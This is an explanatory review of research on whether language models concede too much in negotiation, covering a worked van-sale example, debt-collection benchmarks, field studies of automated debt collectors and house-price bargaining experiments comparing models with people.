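# Do language models concede too much in negotiation, and does adding more agents correct it?

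## What does it mean to concede too much?

Negotiation is the exchange of proposals between parties who want different things but may both gain from an agreement. Some firms and many researchers now use large language models to negotiate. A recurring complaint is that these models concede too much. Researchers have reported that they give up more than people do in tests of debt collection and haggling over a house. Whether a model concedes too much depends on how much it should concede, which can be defined in more than one way.

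### A van for sale

Suppose a small firm sends a negotiator to sell a used delivery van. The firm is the *principal*, the party the negotiator represents. A dealer will pay $8,000 for the van at any time. That is the firm's *outside option*, what it gets if the talks fail (BATNA in textbooks, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). It sets the firm's *reservation price*, the worst price it would accept, at $8,000. The buyer can get an equally good van elsewhere for $10,000, so the buyer's reservation price is $10,000. Any price between $8,000 and $10,000 leaves both sides better off than walking away. This is the *bargaining range*, which the literature calls the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Neither side knows the other's reservation price, so neither knows how wide the range is or whether one exists.

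The talks go as follows.

| Round | Seller asks | Buyer bids | Seller's concession | As part of the seller's remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,600 | $7,800 | – | – |
| 2 | $10,000 | $8,200 | $600 | 23% |
| 3 | $9,500 | $8,500 | $500 | 25% |
| 4 | $9,100 | $8,800 | $400 | 27% |
| End | accepts $8,800 | – | $300 | 27% |

The *opening offer* is each side's first price. A *concession* is a move from one's previous position towards the other side's demand. The seller's last concession is accepting the buyer's $8,800. *Surplus* is what a party gains from the deal compared with having no deal. Here the seller gains $800 and the buyer $1,200. The seller's share of the surplus is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), where *p* is the agreed price, *s* is the seller's reservation price and *b* is the buyer's. In this deal the seller gets 40% and the buyer 60%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral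 Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. The last column of the table follows the paper's measure of concession rate, which is the size of a step divided by the distance that still separated the seller's offer from *s*.

In a negotiation over price alone, one side's gain is the other's loss. But a job offer includes a salary, a start date and a location, so the two sides can increase the total value by trading what each cares less about. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses, therefore scores the whole contract. Each party's surplus is the value of all the terms together minus the value of its outside option, so an employer loses no surplus by giving way on a start date it doesn't care about.

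### Four ways to give too much away

The seller could have done worse in the van negotiation through any of four faults, and they call for different cures.

The quickest way to concede too much is to open too weakly. If the seller had opened at $9,000, they would have lost the upper half of the bargaining range before the buyer replied, because raising the price later looks dishonest and many tests forbid it. A weak opening isn't strictly a concession, since there is no earlier position to move from, but the seller still loses the money. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 90 studies of people and found that ambitious openings led to better terms than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect, but also to more talks that ended without a deal.

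A negotiator can make the mistake of conceding too early. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, describe the timing of concessions with a standard curve. After a fraction *t* of the available time, the negotiator has made a fraction *t*^(1/β) of the total concession it is prepared to make. When β is 1, it concedes at a steady rate, so a seller prepared to come down from $10,600 to $8,800 is asking $9,700 halfway through the talks. With β at 3, the seller has already made 79% of its concession by then and is asking about $9,170, while with β at 0.4 it is still asking about $10,280. All three sellers reach $8,800 if the talks run their full length, but the one that concedes early has little left to trade by the time the buyer begins to concede.

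Steps can also be too large. A drop from $10,600 straight to $9,000 uses up 62% of the seller's room and suggests to the buyer that another such drop may follow. In seven studies with 2,311 participants, *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* found that offers that fall by shrinking steps, such as $1,500, $1,210, $1,180 and $1,170, signal that a negotiator is nearing a limit and lead the other side to make less ambitious counteroffers. Most negotiators don't shrink their steps unprompted, but the van seller did, with steps of $600, $500, $400 and $300.

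The last fault is accepting terms worse than no deal, for example by selling the van for $7,900 when the dealer would have paid $8,000. Economists call the rule against this *individual rationality*. A seller could defend a price of $8,800, but $7,900 is clearly too low. Bergemann and colleagues tested for this fault by including 200 listings, out of 600, where no price could suit both sides, so any deal had to leave at least one side worse off. Across all opponents, the five models tested as sellers made such deals in between 0% (OpenAI's o3) and 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of cases, but GPT-4.1's rate rose to 11.5% when o3 was the buyer.

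A negotiator can have one of these faults without the others. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in 1,800 price negotiations each. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly when a deal was possible but kept to its limit when no deal was possible. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes breached its own limit when there was no deal to be made.

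Nor is a fast concession a fault in itself. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, o3 had the highest concession rate of any seller and still took the largest share of the surplus, 77%, because it opened at about three times its reservation price and so had a great deal to concede. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest rate among the buyers, without any such cushion. It took 24% of the surplus, the least of any buyer, and it also closed the fewest deals, which is awkward for anyone who supposes that generosity at least buys agreement. (These are correlations across five models, and as a seller the same Gemini model did reasonably well.)

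Research on human bargaining usually groups the opening offer with the number, size and timing of concessions, and describes the combination as a hard or soft line. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014) combined 34 such studies in *Being tough or being nice?* and found that the hard line earned more money, while the soft line left people feeling better about the negotiation and each other. This grouping is too coarse for diagnosing a language model, because a developer who knows only that the model is "soft" can't tell whether to change its opening offer or its later concessions.

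### Too much by whose standard?

*Over-concession* means giving away more than a stated standard calls for. Three standards are in use, and each gives a different answer for the van.

One standard is what people do in the same position. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* that bargainers in seven real settings, including used cars, injury claims and auto-rickshaw rides, favour offers halfway between the last two on the table. In the van negotiation, the last two offers were $9,100 and $8,800, so a person with this habit would have countered with $8,950. If the buyer would have agreed to that, the seller who took $8,800 conceded $150 too much. The house-price experiment also compares models with people. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Rationalis?* that people with limits of $225,000 and $235,000 settled near the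 middle, while two of four models settled at the seller's limit.

The human standard is easy to understand but hard to apply. The model and the person need the same information and comparable opponents, and the comparison also depends on who the people are. The human negotiators in *PieArena* were business-school students at the end of a negotiation course, a tougher comparison than passers-by. People may also negotiate badly. For example, a habit of meeting halfway rewards whoever made the more extreme opening offer, regardless of what the van is worth.

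A theoretically rational agent instead picks the offer with the highest expected surplus. At the end of round 4, the seller can get a certain surplus of $800 by accepting. Suppose the buyer would agree to $8,950 with a probability of 90% and to $9,100 with a probability of 80%, and that a refusal ends the talks. The expected surplus is then 0.9 × $950 = $855 for countering at $8,950 and 0.8 × $1,100 = $880 for holding at $9,100. The rational seller holds, despite a 20% chance of having to sell the van to the dealer. By this standard, both the seller who accepted and the person who split the difference conceded too much.

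The best price depends on the probabilities, which a real seller has to guess. Zhang and colleagues avoid the guesswork by writing the program that the model negotiates against. Because they know its rules, they can calculate the best policy against it by working through the possible courses of the negotiation. They note that this policy is optimal only for their simulator. Bargaining theory also defines the right price in other ways. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution divides the surplus equally between two parties in symmetric positions, which would put the van at $9,000. Researchers who report that a model fell short of "the optimum" therefore need to specify which optimum they mean.

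Whether a seller concedes too much also depends on what the principal asked for. If the firm said "sell it by Friday, anything over $8,500 will do", then $8,800 is a good result, and the rational seller who risked the sale for another $300 made a mistake. If the firm had said "nothing below $9,000", both the $8,800 deal and the $8,950 at which an ordinary person would have settled would breach that instruction. In freight brokerage, Nguyen and colleagues describe brokers who work with a floor, a target and a ceiling for each load. When the floor and target are only 1 or 2% apart, the broker should concede quickly, because leaving a load uncovered costs more than paying a slightly high rate.

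The third standard, the principal's instructions, is the one that matters to a firm that wants a machine to bargain for it, although the other two are easier to turn into a benchmark. In principle, theory could account for the same information. A firm that must sell by Friday has a worse outside option than the dealer's $8,000 suggests, and a calculation that included the deadline would show that the seller should accept. But principals rarely write down everything that matters to them, and a negotiator usually has only a limit and a sentence or two to go on.

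### What agreement rates and averages leave out

The easiest thing to count in a negotiation test is how often the talks end in a deal. As a measure of skill it is close to useless on its own, since a seller who accepts every bid above the reservation price will rarely fail to sell. Zhang and colleagues make the point with arithmetic. When no deal is worth zero,

average surplus = agreement rate × average surplus in the deals made.

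When a deal was feasible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 99.3% of the time. In those deals, Doubao took 52% of the surplus on average and Claude took 70%. A fixed rule that used no language model and gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit at every offer also reached agreement 99.9% of the time, but took 39% of the surplus.

An average over all cases can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish poor terms from failure to agree. If one negotiator sells ten vans at $8,500 each, and another sells five at $9,000 and sends five to the dealer, both average $500 of surplus per van. But the first needs to hold out for higher prices, and the second needs to close more sales. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in *TERMS-Bench*, had both problems. It reached agreement in 52% of feasible cases and took 36% of the surplus when it did, for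 an overall figure of 0.19. Matching Claude on either agreement rate or share of the surplus would have raised that to about 0.36. In debt collection, too, average recovery may be low because the collector agreed to generous repayment plans or because it reached no plan with some debtors.

Excluding failed negotiations does not solve the problem, because a hard bargainer who loses every difficult customer will still show very good prices on the easy ones. Petrowsky and colleagues warn that studies of human negotiators have often excluded failed talks and may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of bold opening offers. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) handles the problem sensibly by reporting agreed prices as conditional on a deal, along with the opening offers, net concessions and final gap between the parties, which exist for every run.

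Negotiations can also fail without anyone making a mistake. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are private and each side can misstate its own, no voluntary trading arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

### Putting a language model in the seat

A researcher turns a language model into a negotiator by writing a prompt. In the experiments by Bergemann and colleagues, the prompt states whether the model is buying or selling, the item, the reservation price and the formula for surplus, and it forbids deals that lose money. The other side never sees this prompt. The model then acts through a short list of structured commands that let it make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait, or quit. The commands matter because ordinary conversation is vague about commitment. If a model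 writes that it "could perhaps see $9,000", a researcher cannot tell whether that was an offer, and so cannot measure a concession.

A test's results also depend on the prompt and on which models are tested. Bergemann and colleagues advised their models to open aggressively and taper their concessions, while Zhang and colleagues assigned a reservation price as a hard limit and otherwise left the bargaining style to the model. For *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues first ran candidate models through a scenario in which no deal could benefit both sides, and kept only those that reliably walked away. This screening is reasonable, but it means their results cannot show how common the worst of the four faults is among models in general.

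People are slow and expensive to test against, so most tests use a *simulated counterpart*, a language model that takes the person's place and is sometimes a copy of the model under test. This makes large experiments affordable, but the result depends on both models. As a seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash and 68% from another copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues instead let their fixed program decide every price and acceptance, and used a language model only to put the decisions into words.

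In all these set-ups, a single model can read the message, decide what to do and write the reply. *Multi-agent deliberation* divides that work among several model instances with different roles, which plan, criticise or revise a decision before the other side sees it. Suppose the van seller were built this way. One instance drafts a message accepting $8,800. A second keeps the plan for the whole negotiation, which is to stay at $9,100 until round 5. A third compares the draft with the plan and sends it back for revision, so the buyer receives only the revised message, which holds at $9,100. "Multi-agent" is sometimes also used to describe the buyer and seller in a simulated negotiation, but here all the instances are on the same side.

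This design is one kind of *scaffold*, meaning prompts, modules or tools placed around a model without retraining it. *PieArena* has a lighter version, in which one module tracks what the other side seems to want and another sets goals and tactics for each round. Whether such a module counts as a second agent is partly a matter of taste.

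## Do language models concede more than people when they collect debts?

When a borrower stops paying, the lender can often recover more by forgiving part of the debt or allowing extra time than by insisting on the original terms. But a collector who grants these concessions too freely costs the lender money. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, tested fourteen models as debt collectors and reported that they "tend to over-concede compared to human negotiators". This paper is the main source for the claim that models concede more than people when collecting debts.

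### A simulated debt

Wang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, wanted to avoid publishing real borrowers' files. They trained a generative network on 40,000 debt records from 2024 and used it to produce nearly 2,000 artificial ones. They picked 975 that matched the real mix of debt size, sex and days overdue, and kept 390 of those for testing. The artificial records looked convincing to finance professionals, who were shown 50 of them mixed with 50 built from random numbers. The professionals picked out 47 of the random records and none of the others.

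The data on debtors' finances is less reliable, and much of the scoring depends on it. Lenders don't usually know what a borrower owns, earns and spends, so the researchers estimated these figures with a linear model and added random noise.

The collector and the debtor have to settle four terms.

| Term | Permitted range | Collector's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on the debt | 0–30% | Usually none |
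| Share to pay up front | 5–50% | At least 25% |
| Time to make that payment | 1–14 days | Within 7 days |
| Instalments for the rest | 3–24 months | Preferably 3 or 6 months |

The instructions allow easier terms for debtors in severe hardship but warn the collector that debtors may exaggerate. The models can therefore be judged against the principal's instructions as well as the human standard.

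The two sides take turns. On each turn a negotiator writes a private thought, a message to the other side and a formal action, which asks for, accepts or rejects a value for one or more of the terms. The talks succeed once the two sides have agreed on all four terms, and fail if they run out of turns. The collector knows the size and age of the debt but not the debtor's finances. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, plays the debtor in every comparison of collectors. Its prompt describes the lender's usual policy, urges it to seek a discount and more time, and lets it decide how much to reveal. (The choice of debtor matters, since the scores moved a good deal when the researchers put other models in that role.)

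An example in the paper shows how hard the collector's job is. Zhang San owes 15,700 yuan, about $2,200, and asks for 24 monthly instalments because his business has failed. The collector refuses. They settle on a 5% discount, with a quarter of the debt due within five days and the rest over twelve months. But Zhang San has 495 yuan left each day after his expenses, enough to clear the whole debt in 32 days. Because the collector can't see his accounts, it has given him a discount and most of a year that he didn't need.

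### Scoring the repayment plan

After a deal, a program projects the debtor's assets and remaining debt over two years. The plan counts as a success if the debtor's assets stay above 500 yuan. Wang and colleagues summarise the results in three indices.

The *Creditor's Recovery Index* measures how much of the debt comes back and how fast:

0.25 × success rate + 0.25 × recovery rate + 0.20 × (1 − *q*/180) + 0.15 × (1 − *h*/360) + 0.15 × (1 − *f*/720)

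Here *q*, *h* and *f* are the average numbers of days until the debtor has repaid a quarter, half and all of the debt. The recovery rate is one minus the discount, or zero if the plan fails. Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest Qwen model in the test, had a success rate of 98% and a recovery rate of 87.15%, and its debtors took 46, 214 and 437 days to reach the three milestones. Its index is therefore

0.245 + 0.218 + 0.149 + 0.061 + 0.059 = 0.732.

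Half of the index rewards success and a low discount, and the other half rewards speed. A collector who never gives a discount can still lose many points by agreeing to a long instalment plan.

The *Debtor's Health Index* measures how well the debtor's finances hold up under the plan. Wang and colleagues sort debtors into five tiers by their assets, with the worst tier below 2,000 yuan and the next from 2,000 to 5,000. The index is

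1.2 × (1 − *a*/30) + 0.8 × (1 − *b*/250) − *v*,

where *a* and *b* are the average numbers of days the debtor spends in the worst and second-worst tiers over two years, and *v* is the variance of the debtor's tier over one year. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this gives 1.087 + 0.546 − 0.84 = 0.793. The variance term is a little odd, because a debtor whose finances steadily improve also moves between tiers and so loses marks.

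The *Comprehensive Collection Index* combines the two. It is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either index is low:

(1 + θ²) × *C* × *D* / (*C* + θ² × *D*), with θ = 2,

where *C* is the creditor's index and *D* is the debtor's. Qwen-2.5-7B scores 5 × 0.732 × 0.793 / (0.732 + 4 × 0.793) = 0.743. Setting θ to 2 gives the creditor's index four times the weight of the debtor's.

Two of these formulas differ from the versions printed in the paper, which can't produce the published results. In the Debtor's Health Index, the paper prints a weight of 1.5 instead of the 1.2 used above. With a weight of 1.5, Qwen-2.5-7B would score 1.065 instead of the reported 0.793, while 1.2 reproduces the scores of all fourteen models. The paper also prints 2θ² instead of 1 + θ², which would give the same model a combined score of 1.19. These look like printing errors, and they don't change the comparison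 between models and people.

The human professionals come first whether or not the creditor and debtor count equally, but the weighting changes how the models rank. GPT-4o has the second-best combined score of the fourteen models, but it would be second from last if the two sides counted equally.

### What the professionals did differently

For the human baseline, two finance professionals did the collector's job with the same written instructions as the models, and Wang and colleagues averaged their results. The table compares their scores with those of four models.

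| Collector | Recovery rate | Days to repay 25% | Days to repay all | Creditor's Recovery Index | Debtor's Health Index | Comprehensive Collection Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 98.5% | 18 | 261 | 0.861 | 0.740 | 0.834 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3% | 35 | 312 | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 27 | 297 | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.774 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.2% | 46 | 437 | 0.732 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
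| MiniMax | 92.8% | 39 | 401 | 0.776 | 0.591 | 0.730 |

The headline claim is right about the direction of the difference. All fourteen models recovered less than the professionals, with recovery rates from 87% to 96%, and took longer than them to recover a quarter, half and all of the debt.

Recovery rates can mix generosity with failure, because a failed plan counts as zero. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B give a cleaner comparison, since all of their plans succeeded. Their recovery rates imply average discounts of 4.2% and 11.0%, against 1.5% for the professionals. On Zhang San's debt, that would be the difference between forgiving about 670 or 1,730 yuan and forgiving about 240. (The definition doesn't fit every row. OpenAI's o1-mini recovered 94.6% of the debt with a success rate of 94%, which should be impossible.)

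The models were also slower to recover the debt. Wang and colleagues write that they took two to three times as long as people to recover the first quarter of it, but only six of the fourteen models took more than twice as long. ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 21 days, compared with 18 for the professionals.

This weakness is hard to see in the models' messages. Graduate students rated the dialogues for fluency and consistency on a five-point scale and gave Doubao-pro 4.91 and the professionals 4.93, yet Doubao-pro's combined score was 0.760 and the professionals' was 0.834. Doubao-pro lacked *decision rationality*, meaning terms that fit the principal's goals and the other side's real circumstances. Changing its tone would probably not have helped much, since telling another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, to be strict only raised its combined score from 0.764 to 0.766.

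### Generosity or poor aim?

Only two of the fourteen models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B, left debtors better off than the professionals did, so excessive kindness alone doesn't explain the other twelve models' results. Qwen-2.5-7B did concede too much in the ordinary sense. It gave large discounts and long repayment periods, and the lender lost money while the debtors stayed in better financial health.

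The other twelve models conceded more than the professionals and still left their debtors worse off. MiniMax's debtors, for example, had on average 140 more days to finish paying than the professionals' debtors and got a larger discount, but they spent 7.1 days in the worst tier, compared with 3.8 for the professionals' debtors. This can happen when a collector gives long instalment plans to people with good incomes and demands large payments up front from people with no cash.

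GPT-4o has a milder version of the same fault. It came closest to the professionals on the Creditor's Recovery Index, at 0.844 against 0.861, but it scored only 0.580 against 0.740 on debtor health. Its main problem was who received its concessions, more than how much it conceded in total. If it offered every debtor 3% less, it would recover more money but leave its debtors no healthier.

But the gap in debtor health is smaller than it looks. GPT-4o's debtors spent an average of 6.2 days of the two years in the worst tier, compared with 3.8 for the professionals' debtors. Each extra day in that tier lowers the index by 0.04, so those 2.4 days account for more than half of the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from about seven extra days in the second-worst tier and slightly more movement between tiers. A few debtors in serious trouble could produce these averages.

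### How far to trust the human baseline

The human score comes from only two people, which is thin evidence for a claim about human negotiators. Both were finance professionals, so they are a sensible standard for a lender but tell us little about people in general. Wang and colleagues report only the pair's average, so a reader can't tell whether the two agreed. They gave the professionals a combined score of 0.840 in an earlier version of the paper and 0.834 in the published version, which mentions a third professional who arbitrated. This small change puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 0.05 of the human score, but Wang and colleagues still write that every model is further away than that.

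The number of debtors may also be smaller than it seems. The results table has 70 averages in days, five for each of fourteen models, covering three repayment milestones and two tiers. All are multiples of 0.02, as averages of whole days over 50 debtors would be. Averages over 390 debtors would almost never all be multiples of 0.02. If each model faced only 50 debtors in these measures, a single failed plan would move the success rate by two percentage points, and one or two unlucky debtors could account for GPT-4o's poor health score.

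Small differences between models therefore mean little. Wang and colleagues concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, suit the task less well than ordinary ones, based on combined scores of 0.759 for DeepSeek-R1 against 0.771 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.760 for o1-mini against 0.771 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference between models and people is better supported, because it has the same sign for all fourteen models on recovery and on all three milestones. But every model was compared with the same two people, so if those two were unusually firm, all fourteen comparisons would be biased in the same direction.

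### Debtors with tempers

Some real debtors deny responsibility, dare the collector to sue, or don't understand what they signed. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, built a second benchmark, DebtBench, to include such people. They analysed 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors and used language models to turn the patterns into 11,000 fictional debtors, 1,000 of them for testing. Each has a financial background, a personality, a level of legal and financial knowledge, and a life story, such as a lost job or a relative's medical bills. The four terms and the collector's instructions are much the same as before. Qwen3-32B, a newer Qwen model, plays all the debtors.

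Yang and colleagues tested sixteen models as collectors, including DebtGPT, which they trained for the task. Ant Group also supported this work, and the two papers share two authors, so DebtBench is not an independent check on the earlier result.

Yang and colleagues report that models "frequently over-concede to secure agreements", and they point to low collection rates. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 85.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 collected 42.4% and Llama-3-8B only 37.8%. The paper compares the models with the lender's usual terms. Its main table has no human collectors, so the claim can't mean that models conceded more than people would.

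These figures look like evidence of enormous generosity until one reads the definition. The collection rate is one minus the discount for each deal, averaged over all negotiations, with zero for every negotiation that ends without a deal. The success rate here is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, whereas in the earlier benchmark it was the share of plans the debtor could complete. Dividing the collection rate by the success rate therefore gives the average share of the debt that the collector preserved in the deals it closed:

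- GPT-4o: 85.53 / 89.00 = 96.1%
- Claude Sonnet 4: 42.38 / 43.54 = 97.3%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 48.29 / 49.10 = 98.4%

Across all sixteen models, this share ranged from 93.1% to 98.4%, so the average discount in a closed deal was between 1.6% and 6.9%. Most of the uncollected money was owed by debtors who never agreed to a deal. GPT-4o fell 14.5 percentage points short of full collection, and failed talks accounted for 11 of those points. For every other model, failed talks accounted for a larger part of the shortfall.

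Gemini 2.5 Pro gave discounts about as small as those of the two professionals in the earlier test, but it reached agreement in fewer than half of its cases. Its discounts may be small partly because the debtors who agreed were probably easier to deal with. Even so, a lender who saw its 48% collection rate and told it to be tougher might well make matters worse.

### More time instead of a discount

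A discount is only one kind of concession, and the collection rate ignores the others. A collector who lets a debtor pay 5% now and the rest over two years has a perfect collection rate as long as it forgives nothing. Yang and colleagues measure speed separately, with a score they call collection efficiency. For a single deal it is

(1 − *d*) × (*u*/*t* + (1 − *u*)/(30*m*)),

where *d* is the discount, *u* is the share paid up front, *t* is the number of days allowed for that payment and *m* is the number of monthly instalments. A deal on the lender's usual terms, with no discount, 25% within seven days and the rest over six months, scores 0.25/7 + 0.75/180, or about 4% of the debt per day.

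The models score between 0.61 and 1.21. The scale isn't labelled, but only an average in percent per day would produce numbers of this size. Failed talks may count as zero in that average, so dividing each score by the model's success rate is fairer to the models. Claude Sonnet 4 then reaches 2.7% per day, Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches 2.0%, and the other fourteen models fall between 1.3% and 1.7%, all well below 4%.

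In the deals they closed, the models forgave little of the debt but accepted small or late first payments and long schedules. These terms are better evidence of over-concession than the collection rates, at least when judged against the principal's instructions. In one example, an unemployed debtor offers to pay 20% up front if he gets a 10% discount, and Qwen3-8B agrees at once. When he says that 20% is still a bit tight, the model accepts 15% and doubles the repayment period from six months to twelve.

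It is harder to say how much of this leniency was a mistake. The instructions permit easier terms in cases of hardship, and many of these debtors are in hardship. Yang and colleagues point out that more than 90% of the plans were affordable, which suggests that the models could have asked for more. But their affordability test counts the debtor's whole income, with no deduction for rent or food beyond a 5% safety margin. A comparison with experienced human collectors would have helped, because they might also have given Leo his twelve months.

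### Who gets the discount

Yang and colleagues also report the results by type of debtor, averaged across the collectors. The discounts below again come from dividing the collection rate by the success rate.

| Type of debtor | Share of debtors | Talks ending in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Plans with affordable instalments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 38% | 52.8% | 6.2% | 97.4% |
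| Avoidant | 31% | 65.1% | 3.6% | 95.6% |
| Helpless | 25% | 80.4% | 4.2% | 90.7% |
| Cooperative | 6% | 86.1% | 3.1% | 99.6% |

Confrontational debtors were the hardest to reach a deal with, and those who did agree got the largest discounts. Helpless debtors got discounts about a third smaller, although they were the most likely to end up with instalments they couldn't afford. GPT-4o followed the same pattern, with an average discount of 4.6% for confrontational debtors and 2.7% for helpless ones.

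The lender's instructions reserve discounts for people who can't pay. Collectors following them would have given the largest discounts to the helpless debtors, unless the confrontational ones were poorer, and the affordability figures don't suggest they were. The models seem to have responded more to pressure than to need. In the earlier benchmark, GPT-4o and MiniMax also made concessions to the wrong people.

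Reasoning models did worse again, this time by larger margins. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, closed 52% of its cases, against 57% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, closed 71%, against 76% for Qwen3-32B. Yang and colleagues read the dialogues and found that o1-mini often kept asking hostile debtors factual questions when it needed to calm them down first. Failing to reach agreement doesn't show that reasoning makes a model generous. In the deals they closed, DeepSeek-R1 gave about half the discount that DeepSeek-V3 did (2.2% against 4.5%), but QwQ-32B gave twice as much as Qwen3-32B.

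### Real debtors on the telephone

Field experiments with real borrowers would settle more than another simulation, but the available ones don't test whether language models concede more than people. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI collectors among 3,514 people in eleven European countries, but it measured attitudes such as trust and stigma, not how much anyone repaid. In *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, a field experiment with 7,839 borrowers, an algorithm decided whom to call in one group, but human agents made all the calls.

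The closest evidence comes from a large Chinese consumer lender that has used automated callers since 2018. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied its records from 2021 to 2023 in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* The lender had randomly assigned some overdue borrowers either to human callers throughout, or to an automated caller for the first four days of calls and human callers after that. By the fifth day after the due date, the automated caller had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers had. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but 0.7 points remained after a year.

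Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below and just above 300 yuan, the limit up to which the lender leaves debts with the automated caller. People took over the debts just above the limit by the sixth day at the latest. The automated caller was 9 points behind after a month and still 5 points behind after a year.

This caller recognised speech, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, so it was not a large language model of the kind that the two benchmarks tested. It could also concede almost nothing. It asked borrowers to pay within two hours and, if they wanted longer, could extend the deadline only to the end of the day. Human callers could accept a promise to pay by the end of the next day. The machine collected less money than the human callers despite being stricter.

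Low recovery alone is therefore poor evidence of conceding too much. The machine recovered less partly because it called less often, but Choi and colleagues also compared only the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers who spoke to the machine were 21 percentage points less likely to promise repayment and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Those who did promise were less likely to keep their word than those who promised a human. Borrowers the machine called first were also one to two points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

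Language models can converse far more flexibly than this caller could, and they may be better at getting promises. But neither benchmark can measure whether borrowers would feel bound by a promise to a language model. In the projections by Wang and colleagues, a debtor keeps to the agreed plan for as long as the money lasts, whether a person or a machine negotiated it.

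## Do they concede more than people when they bargain over prices?

A price is easier to judge than a repayment plan, which has several terms and whose generosity depends on what the debtor can afford. If the experimenter sets both reservation prices, the agreed price alone shows how the two sides divided the surplus. Three groups of researchers have compared people and language models on the same price-bargaining task, each time pairing people with people and models with models.

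### Selling the same house

The human negotiations in the house-price experiment predate the models it tests. They come from *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), which recruited about 520 people, most of them students, to buy and sell an imaginary house. Both sides saw an asking price of $240,000, a description of the house and the prices of three similar homes nearby. Only the seller knew the seller's minimum, $225,000, and only the buyer knew the buyer's maximum, $235,000. Each side earned $1 for every $1,000 by which the price beat its own limit, and nothing if the talks failed. In 230 negotiations the two sides could only type numbers, and in 178 they talked over an audio call.

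The average price was $229,900 for people who typed and $229,800 for people who talked, almost exactly halfway between the limits of $225,000 and $235,000. Talking also cut the standard deviation of the prices from $10,400 to $3,100. The larger figure is a reason for caution about using people as the standard, because prices within the limits can't have a standard deviation above $5,000. Some of the people who typed must have agreed to a price outside the limits, or mistyped.

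Shah and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the human study, gave similar instructions to four small OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. They ran 100 negotiations per model, in which one copy of the model sold the house to another. The table gives the results for negotiations in ordinary language. When the models could exchange only numbers, the median prices were the same or up to $500 lower.

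| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

The median price in sales by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini was $225,000, the lowest the sellers were supposed to accept. Unless any sellers went below that limit, at least half of these sales closed at exactly $225,000, which left those sellers no better off than if they had kept the house.

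Shah and colleagues write that these two models gravitate to $225,000 "regardless of role", but the buyer and seller in a sale necessarily share one price. At $225,000, the copy buying the house gets the entire $10,000 of surplus, leaving none for the copy selling it. A model that was equally soft in both roles would tend to end up near the middle, as people do. These models were poor sellers but, at least against themselves, excellent buyers, so this result gives a firm no reason to avoid GPT-4o-mini for purchasing.

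In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a test with no human negotiators. When models bargained over several attributes of a deal at once, the sellers were more accommodating than the buyers overall.

### A target the seller would accept

The instructions in the role sheets may explain part of the tilt. The human buyers were told to get as close to $220,000 as possible, and the sellers as close to $240,000 as possible. Each target was $15,000 better than that side's limit, and neither was within reach, because the other side would lose money by accepting it.

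The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print give a target of $225,000, which is exactly the seller's reservation price. If the buyer opens at this target, a seller that takes the first acceptable bid will sell at $225,000 straight away. If the buyer had opened at $220,000, even a very weak seller would have had to refuse. The printed prompts belong to a later part of the study, but in the main part, too, the typical buyer's offers centred on $225,000 for all four models. The seller still made a mistake by treating its reservation price as a goal, but the prompt may have made that mistake as expensive as it could be.

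Shah and colleagues also report that, in conversation, sellers run on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their reservation prices early, against instructions, but they don't give a rate. A buyer who learns that $225,000 would be enough has no reason to offer more. The researchers report the same fault for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini in the numbers-only version, where a seller can reveal its reservation price only by offering it, which is a very large concession.

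People had a stronger reason to keep their limit secret. They had read in their role sheets that they would lose their pay if they revealed how it was calculated, and the calculation included their limit.

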